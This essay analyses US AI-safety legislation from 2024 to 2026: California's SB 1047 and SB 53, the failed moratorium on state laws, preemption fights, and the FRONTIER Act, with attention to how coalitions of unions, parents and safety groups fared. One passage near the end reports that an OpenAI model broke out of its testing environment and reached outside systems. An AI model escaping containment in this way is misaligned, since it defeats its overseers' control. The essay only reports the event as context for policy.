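The best evidence on whether allies with other motives help or hinder safety laws comes from American legislatures, since nobody has tested the question experimentally. Since 2024, these legislatures have dealt with several bills on frontier models and several attempts to override state AI laws. Unions, parents, conservatives and safety advocates have often lobbied on the same side.

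Leicht expects such an alliance to be better at blocking bills than at passing them, because its members can oppose a bill for different reasons but must agree on its content to pass it. Suppose that five groups each have a 30 per cent chance of finding something intolerable in any given bill. The chance that all five will accept it is 17 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for two groups. Real groups influence one another, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show why adding allies can make an alliance more likely to block a bill and less likely to agree on one.

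### Two California bills

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Under the bill, developers that spent more than $100 million training a model would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and hire outside auditors. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm sponsored the bill with the youth group Encode and a group that campaigns on economic inequality. The actors' union and the National Organization for Women also urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did several of the state's Democrats in Congress.

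Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. Twelve days earlier he had signed two bills that the actors' union wanted, limiting the use of digital copies of performers. As Leicht would expect, the safety advocates' ally got its laws while they did not get theirs. But the bills were separate, so the union did not have to give up one to get the other, and Newsom's stated objection was to the text of SB 1047 rather than to its supporters.

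Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener drew on their report for a milder bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, and it has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, and not punish employees who warn of such risks. They do not have to be able to shut a model down, and before the final vote legislators removed a requirement for outside audits. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) points out that Elon Musk's company xAI complies by publishing a bare-bones document that describes its precautions in general terms.

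The bill's backers had changed little since 2024, but its text was weaker and companies resisted it less (Anthropic endorsed it). So the frontier clauses did shrink in the bargaining, though under pressure from developers and a governor rather than from a union that wanted room in the bill for other provisions.

### The 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's main budget bill by a single vote. Few people had noticed that it contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, said afterwards that the moratorium violated states' rights and that she would have voted against the bill if she had known the moratorium was in it.

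The moratorium then met opposition in the Senate for reasons that had little in common. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Transformer that it would undo a law her state had just passed to protect children, and that the Texas legislature would not meet again for two years. Seventeen Republican governors objected to losing the power to protect their citizens. Senator Marsha Blackburn represented Tennessee, which had a law against using AI to copy musicians' voices, an important issue for Nashville's music industry. Steve Bannon, the populist broadcaster and former Trump adviser, did not want "tech bros" to go without rules for a decade.

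The moratorium's opponents on the Senate Commerce Committee presented this variety of reasons as a strength in the committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. It quotes the consumer group Public Citizen, which complained that states would have to choose between protecting their residents and getting federal money for broadband. It also quotes Amodei, who thought ten years was far too long because AI could fundamentally change the world within two. His reason is the closest of them all to a safety advocate's.

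Senator Ted Cruz, who championed the moratorium, tried to split the opposition by agreeing with Blackburn on a version that would last five years and exempt some laws on subjects such as child safety and performers' likenesses. The AFL-CIO (2025), the main federation of American unions, told senators that this was "dangerously worse than the original version", and Bannon and others complained to Blackburn's office. Blackburn then abandoned the deal, and early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

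The failed compromise is more informative than the final vote count. The count exaggerates how much senators agreed, because Cruz and other supporters of the moratorium voted to remove it once they knew they had lost. Cruz had earlier offered exemptions for two of the allies' causes, and the alliance held anyway. But Blackburn had been willing to accept the offer, and she backed out because the exemptions looked too weak to protect children and artists. She didn't mention frontier models as a reason, so a better-drafted exemption might have split the alliance.

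Opposition to the moratorium is also weak evidence of support for new rules. Paxton told Transformer that she wanted Texas to remain a "light touch regulation state". She was a valuable ally against the moratorium, but a bill requiring tests of frontier models could easily have lost her support.

### A second attempt, and an executive order

Republican leaders tried again that autumn, this time by seeking to put preemption into the annual defence bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The AFL-CIO wrote to every representative on behalf of nearly 15 million workers. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) voted by a large majority to oppose the plan, citing faulty facial recognition, deepfakes, chatbots with few protections for minors, and teenagers whom AI had encouraged to harm themselves. All of these concerns would apply even if AI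 never became more capable than it was then.

The final text of the defence bill, released on 7 December 2025, left out preemption after opposition from both parties, according to Demand Progress' *AI Preemption* (2026). Safety advocates and their allies all disliked preemption and succeeded in keeping it out. They failed to keep in the GAIN AI Act, a chip measure that only some of them, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), had supported.

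Four days later Trump signed an executive order on the same subject. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes its two main tools, a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court and a threat to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The order also told officials to draft a law overriding state rules, with exemptions for those on child safety and data centre infrastructure but not for those on frontier safety. This is the clearest case so far of what Leicht had predicted, that the industry's friends would concede the popular causes and fight the obscure one, frontier safety.

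An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a lawsuit can pressure a state to change it. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with one that mostly requires companies to notify people. The original law dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring, so its loss matters little for catastrophic risk, but the same method would work just as well against a law on frontier models. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override laws like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. A coalition that defeats preemption in Congress may still have to defend each state law separately.

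### The draft of June 2026

The next proposal was much harder for safety advocates to judge, because it included safety requirements. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish how they identify catastrophic risks and explain how they manage dangers from models that they use only internally. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Outside auditors would check these developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill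 Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

In exchange, the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. The sponsors said this left laws on how people use AI untouched. Bullock, who studies AI law and mainly worries about catastrophic risk, doubted that courts would read the override so narrowly. Judges usually consider a state law's effect rather than its label. The Supreme Court once struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect told slaughterhouses how to operate, which only the federal government may do. By the same logic, courts might strike down a state law protecting children from harmful chatbots if companies could obey it only by changing how they train their models.

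Bullock thought the draft contained the best federal plan for frontier safety yet, but would do more harm than good as written. He liked that it would give a federal agency $100 million a year and the power to write detailed rules, including rules on auditors' conflicts of interest. But he expected states to pass much stronger laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 as AI became more alarming, and the draft would have prevented them. He also thought it was bad politics to override laws that parents' groups care about in a bill that offered those groups nothing.

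Within hours, the AFL-CIO, the American Civil Liberties Union and the House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the preemption clause. The commission wrote that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment", according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Brad Carson's super PAC had supported one of the commission's leaders, Valerie Foushee, in her primary. Two weeks later, more than 130 groups asked congressional leaders to reject the proposal. Demand Progress, which organised their letter, lists among them a large service workers' union, Public Citizen and the Center for Biological Diversity, a conservation group with no obvious stake in frontier model audits.

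So a broad coalition did help stop a deal on frontier safety. The allies are harder to blame for this because safety groups were among the leading opponents. Carson's group, ARI, was running advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state before Trahan published the draft. Carson called the preemption clause a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state laws into a ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophe and loss of control but still opposed it.

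Most of the allies did not attack the frontier clauses either. In the letter published by Check My Ads, which campaigns against online advertising abuses, the signatories accepted that the draft contained important proposals that Congress should consider without preemption, such as rule-making powers for the federal AI testing office. Their main fear was that companies would call any state law a regulation of "development", and that a state attorney general with a small budget would give up rather than fight for years in court. They wrote, "Set a strong federal floor, and let the states build on it" (quoted in Consumer Federation of America, 2026).

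A few allies seemed to place almost no value on the frontier clauses. In the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026"*, Ben Winters says that Americans want a law to protect their data, pocketbooks, livelihoods and communities, and that the draft protects none of them. Someone who judges a bill by those protections will not give up a state privacy law to get better audits at OpenAI.

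The draft might well have failed without any of them. Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader, supported preemption but said he would look to a different committee chairman for a bill. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, parts of the industry objected too.

### What the opposition got

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which had three sponsors from each party. It keeps the published safety plans, audits and incident reports. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas (transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting), rather than override every state law on development. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI and decide what AI their own agencies buy.

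This is close to the "one-to-one preemption" Bullock had recommended, in which a federal rule replaces only the state rules on the same subject. He had predicted that most safety advocates would then support the bill or stay neutral, and many did. In Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, he calls it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he expected it to be hard to pass. Purser, who had criticised the Sanders moratorium, said the narrower preemption and strong auditing should inspire confidence. Encode's lawyer thought the bill much better than the draft, and Leicht called it a good bill worth pursuing.

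Trahan chose these comments, so they show only that the bill had some supporters. None of the comments came from a union, possibly because unions had no reason to care about the bill once their own laws were safe. If so, their indifference would still be an improvement on active opposition.

The bill also addresses a complaint about the June order against Anthropic. It would let the commerce secretary restrict a frontier model in an emergency, but the secretary would have to justify the order at a quick hearing if the developer requested one. The developer could then go to court. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), no federal official could use any other power to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an official could still avoid the hearing by citing a different reason, such as espionage.

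Some of the changes had causes other than lobbying. Accidents and new capabilities may have done at least as much as any coalition to make legislators take frontier models seriously. Trahan decided to work with Obernolte after Anthropic announced in April how good its Mythos model was at hacking. In the week they introduced the FRONTIER Act, an OpenAI model broke out of its testing environment and reached outside systems. Erin Houchin, one of the Republican sponsors, mentioned the escape in Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that other members unveiled a bill the same day to let the government shut down risky models. A month later, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that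 Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor, wanted the act to include rules on containing models and hoped for a committee vote in September.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no such vote and lists the bill as waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On 16 September, Trahan and her fellow Democrat Don Beyer publicly urged House leaders to act on AI at once. By early December 2026, Congress had passed neither a frontier safety law nor a general override of state AI laws. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in January will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

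The sponsors will face a different Congress, since Democrats won both chambers in November. Trahan has already moved towards the people who opposed her in June. On 19 November she proposed what she calls floor preemption, according to Broadband Breakfast. The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. This is almost exactly what the 130 groups had asked for. It also removes most of what Obernolte and the companies stood to gain, because a developer that still has to obey stricter rules in California does not have one national standard. Somebody would also have to decide which of two different laws is "more protective". The sponsors might gain unions and consumer groups this way and lose Republicans. Republican votes may matter less in the new House, but a Republican president could still veto the result.

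### New York, Illinois and the order of events

While Congress argued, two more states passed frontier safety laws. New York's legislature approved the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to California's law. The final version dropped the legislature's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. As in California, the governor weakened the frontier clauses after the industry complained.

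Illinois went further with SB 315, which its legislature passed in spring 2026, a few weeks before Obernolte and Trahan released their draft, and its governor signed in July. It was the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits begin in 2028. Bullock admires the law but expects trouble, because developers will choose and pay their own auditors and the state has no clear power to write standards for them, so auditors could compete to be the least demanding. Still, Illinois acted after Trump's order had threatened states with lawsuits, so the threat did not deter every state.

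It would be easy to credit or blame the data centre backlash for these laws, but most of them came first.

| Date | Frontier safety and preemption | Data centre restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | |
| July 2025 | Senate removes the moratorium on state AI laws | |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | |
| December 2025 | Congress leaves preemption out of the defence bill; Trump signs his order; Hochul signs the RAISE Act | |
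| March 2026 | White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard | Sanders introduces his moratorium |
| April 2026 | | Maine's legislature passes a moratorium, which the governor vetoes |
| May–June 2026 | Illinois legislature passes SB 315; Obernolte and Trahan release their draft | Harford County bans data centres |
| July 2026 | Illinois governor signs SB 315; FRONTIER Act introduced | Hochul pauses permits for large sites |
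| August–September 2026 | | Abbott freezes grid connections and permits in Texas |
| November 2026 | Trahan proposes floor preemption | Voters take the restrictive side on 40 of 41 local measures |

Hochul signed the RAISE Act seven months before she paused data centres, so the pause cannot have helped or hindered it. Her record shows that a politician can both sign a safety law and restrict data centres, at least in that order. Masley worries about the opposite order, in which a politician restricts data centres and then feels no need to do more. No state has yet passed a frontier safety law after a statewide moratorium, but hardly any has had time to try. Texas will be an early test under Hinojosa.

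The timing also weakens the worry that local bans will provoke Congress into overriding state safety laws, because Republican leaders first tried to override state AI laws in spring 2025, well before the wave of local bans. And Trump's order exempted data centre rules from the law it proposed. So far the federal government has been more willing to tolerate local control over data centres than state regulation of AI models.

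### Allies who asked for frontier rules

Some allies have gone beyond opposing preemption. In March 2026 a group of organisations and public figures published the Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose signatories included Bannon and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. It also covers children, liability and the concentration of power. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, hoped that child safety rules would lead to broader ones. He expected that if chatbots for children had to pass tests before release, legislators would soon add other tests, such as whether a model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon.

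The conservative group Humans First wrote a letter asking for mandatory testing of powerful models. Then in September Sanders and Casar proposed their bill to ban superintelligence. The declaration, the letter and the bill are evidence that allies sometimes take up safety advocates' aims, and that these allies are not only on the left.

They are weak evidence that the allies would make sacrifices for those aims. A union or a church gives up almost nothing by signing a declaration, and a group that began inside the safety movement is hardly a convert to it. A bill is a stronger commitment, but Sanders has several. In June he announced plans for a public fund that would own half of each major AI company. This financial proposal was the one that appealed to the White House, where Roll Call reports that Trump was also interested in giving the public a share. Sanders thinks the government could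 use its votes on company boards to block harmful decisions, but it would also have a large financial interest in the companies' growth, which might make it slower to stop them.

A safety group has also supported unions. In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) signed a letter from unions and think tanks asking Congress to put workers at the centre of federal AI law, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). FLI signed after the organisers had sent the letter, so its signature probably did little to help workers and may have done more to improve FLI's standing with the unions.

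### Super PACs and the charge of partisanship

The victory in the July 2025 vote also provoked opposition. Mark Beall, a lobbyist for AI safeguards, said he could not recall the technology industry losing so badly before. Eight weeks after the vote, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others pledged $200 million to two super PACs that would oppose politicians sceptical of AI, according to Transformer. The donors may already have had plans, but the defeat gave them a strong reason to spend. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group Carson helps to lead, which supports AI regulation.

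One early target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act. The advertisements attacked his former job at the data company Palantir and its work for immigration officers, which suggests that the donors did not expect voters to punish him for regulating AI. The attacks were still a warning to other legislators. Facing such a campaign is expensive and unpleasant even for a candidate who wins, so a legislator with no strong views on frontier models may decide to sponsor a different bill.

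The midterm results are weak evidence of whether this works. In Foushee's primary, money from Carson's side set two wings of the coalition against each other. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says AI was rarely the headline issue in November. Democrats also had many other reasons to do well. The donors most wanted a national law that would override the states, and the new Congress will be less inclined to pass one than the Congress they started with. But if the money persuaded legislators to leave strong clauses out of their bills, the election results would not show it.

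Opponents have also tried to make regulation look partisan or self-interested. In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear in order to capture regulators. Trump's order two months later singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which it claimed might force models to give false answers. This is a real drawback of a broad coalition, because opponents can attack a state's rules on biological weapons along with its rules on bias. These attacks have not yet made frontier safety a party issue in Congress. Obernolte, who supported the ten-year moratorium in 2025, was sponsoring audit legislation a year later. In June 2026, the House science committee also advanced his separate bill to give the federal AI testing office permanent legal status, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

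### How the predictions have fared

Leicht was right that groups with different motives can block preemption together. They did so twice in 2025, and their objections were too varied for Cruz to win them all over at once with concessions. He was also right that they would struggle to write a law together. For each of the three state laws, a few legislators and safety groups wrote a narrow bill that a governor agreed to sign, rather than a broad coalition negotiating a shared text.

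His prediction that partners will drop the frontier clause to save their own bill hasn't been tested in Congress, because no large bill has come close enough to passing for the last few votes to matter. The nearest evidence is Trump's list of exceptions, which protected children's laws and data centre rules but not frontier laws. The governments of California and New York did remove strong clauses, but to satisfy developers. Advocates who worry only about disloyal allies may therefore overlook pressure from developers.

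The June draft is the best evidence on whether a coalition blocks safety deals, and it is mixed. The coalition helped stop a bill that contained strong audits, and seven weeks later safety advocates had a better offer. Leicht had urged them in 2025 to bargain early, before both sides lost influence. Refusing the first offer seems to have worked here, although nobody had planned for the escape of OpenAI's model, which strengthened their position. The delay also means that 2026 is ending with no federal auditors inside the companies. If Democrats and Republicans cannot agree on floor preemption next year, the July version may look like a missed chance.

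Arnold and Toner's advice to look for tools that several groups can use has worked fairly well. Incident reporting and whistleblower protections survived in California, audits became law in Illinois, and even opponents of the June draft liked the idea of a stronger federal testing office. Measures that would slow AI directly, such as the Sanders moratorium and the ban on superintelligence, have not passed either chamber of Congress.

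A vote on something like the July version would distinguish between the remaining explanations. That version would override only rules on frontier models, so the unions and parents would have no state laws of their own to defend. If they fought it anyway, the coalition would be an obstacle to safety laws even when its members had nothing to lose from those laws. If they stayed neutral, safety advocates could bargain over frontier rules without breaking with them. If they lobbied for stronger audits, they would be giving up effort they could have spent on wages or chatbots. That would be the first such sign in Congress that they had adopted safety as a goal of their own.
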